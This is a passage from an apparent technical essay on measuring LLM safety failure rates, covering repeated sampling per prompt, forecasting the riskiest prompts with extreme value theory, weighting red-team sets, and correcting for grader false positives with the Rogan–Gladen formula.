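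Extra replies reduce only the second term. In the running example, suppose every ordinary prompt has the same 1% chance of failure. Getting 100 replies to each of the 100 ordinary prompts would cut the standard error of θ from 0.99 points to about 0.10. If instead the model always fails on 1% of ordinary prompts and never fails on the others, the extra replies would not reduce the standard error.

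In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) give some evidence on which of these is more realistic. They tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, first with five replies per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
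| Unsafe replies, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe reply, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe reply, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

With the extra replies, many more prompts produced at least one failure, but the average failure rate barely changed. Qwen's failures were also concentrated, with about 73% of the prompts producing no unsafe reply in 150 tries. The counts from the five-reply run imply that differences between prompts account for at least 40% of the variance of a single result, so even unlimited replies per prompt would have reduced the standard error by at most about 37%. These prompts all come from a safety benchmark, and the share of variance due to differences between prompts could be different for ordinary traffic.

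Broadwater and Broadwater wanted to find failing prompts with little testing. They trained a model on the first five replies to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. For Qwen, the 10% of these prompts that the model ranked riskiest included 25% of those that later failed. A developer who gives extra tests to risky-looking prompts should average the results for each prompt before applying the weights, because pooling all the replies would count the risky prompts too heavily.

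The same confusion between prompts and responses affects published results. Kaur cites a model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate an interval for the share of such prompts (0.33% to 3.09%) but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

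*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each reply as an independent trial and estimates failure probabilities with the binomial distribution. The paper describes independence as a practical approximation and warns that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if replies are correlated. The method also makes the model's word choice more random to expose failures sooner, so the measured failure rate applies to deployment only if the product uses the same randomness setting.

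### Forecasting the worst prompts

Repeated replies are more useful for predicting the most dangerous prompts that a model will meet. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a given behaviour:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$.
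3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in $n$, where $n$ is the number of deployment prompts, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. The researchers tested the method on prompts asking Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

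In most of these tests, the behaviour was writing one specific harmful sentence. Calculating that sentence's probability takes little compute, but it leaves out other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues instead use their importance-sampling estimates for harmful replies in general. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful questions to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts matched well.

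Both studies drew the test and "deployment" prompts from the same source, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* leaves differences between those sets of prompts for later work. A red-team set would therefore still need weights, but its attacks could be more useful for forecasting the worst prompts than for estimating θ. In the running example, each tested attack represents about 1 in 90,000 deployment prompts. With correct weights, 900 attacks would give much more information about the most dangerous prompts than 1,000 random prompts could. However, the attacks would have to resemble those that users send, and the result would describe only the worst prompts, so it could change greatly while θ barely changes.

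### Errors in labelling failures

So far, the calculations have assumed that every label is correct. Let $r$ be the share of real failures that a grader detects, and $\varepsilon$ the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is then

$$\theta_L=r\theta+\varepsilon(1-\theta).$$

If the true failure rate θ is 0.1%, a grader that catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.1% of safe replies gives an estimate of about 0.2%, because about half the replies it flags are safe. Dobi and colleagues, who built Pinterest's sampling system, use this case to explain why false positives matter more than missed failures when violations are rare. Missing 10% of real failures would lower the estimate by only 10%.

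Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_L-\varepsilon}{r-\varepsilon}.$$

With $r=90\%$ and $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the measured rate is 0.19% and the correction recovers the true θ of 0.1%. But if the developer estimated $\varepsilon$ at 0.15%, the corrected rate would be 0.044%, and an estimate of 0.2% would make it negative. To estimate $\varepsilon$ with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, experts would need to check about 25,000 safe replies. If they checked 25,000 random deployment replies instead, they could estimate θ directly with the same standard error.

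*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* addresses this sensitivity by estimating θ, $r$ and $\varepsilon$ together, while limiting both error rates to ranges plausible given the expert labels. Its basic method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. But the ranges can still be too wide to help when failures are rare. If experts checked 1,000 safe replies and the grader had flagged none of them, the method's default range for $\varepsilon$ would run from about 0.01% to 0.2%. If θ were 0.1%, the top of that range would be twice θ.

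A grader's error rate also varies with the kind of reply. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated grader with a human on 200 replies and found 80% agreement. Their figures imply that the grader wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 replies that the human considered safe, or 16%. Yet it flagged only 0.63% of all of Gemma's replies, so its false-positive rate on those replies must have been far lower.

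A red-team developer can easily misestimate $\varepsilon$ by checking the grader on the red-team set. Suppose the grader in the running example catches every failure but wrongly flags 2% of safe replies to attacks and 0.1% of safe replies to ordinary prompts. Because most of the test prompts are attacks, an unweighted check would put $\varepsilon$ at about 1.8%, but the correct value for deployment is about 0.12%. Subtracting 1.8% from a weighted failure rate of 1.3% would give a negative result. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by estimating the error rates on random subsamples of the items they use to measure prevalence. In production, they report the uncorrected rate unless $\varepsilon$ reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or the grader's bias becomes large enough to look like a real trend.

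A correction that works on average can't repair a single mistake on a heavily weighted prompt. A false positive on an ordinary prompt raises the estimate by about one percentage point in the running example and by five points in the example with 20 ordinary prompts. A missed failure lowers it by the same amount. A grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 100. If the grader detects only 76% of failures, the upper limit for ordinary prompts after a clean test rises from 2.95% to 3.9%.

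When Pinterest's measured prevalence changes unexpectedly, Dobi and colleagues rerun the labelling and send the most influential flagged items to experts. A red-team developer should have experts check the heavily weighted safe verdicts as well, because checking only the flagged replies would remove false positives but not find missed failures. In the running example, this means reading the 100 replies that carry 99% of the weight.
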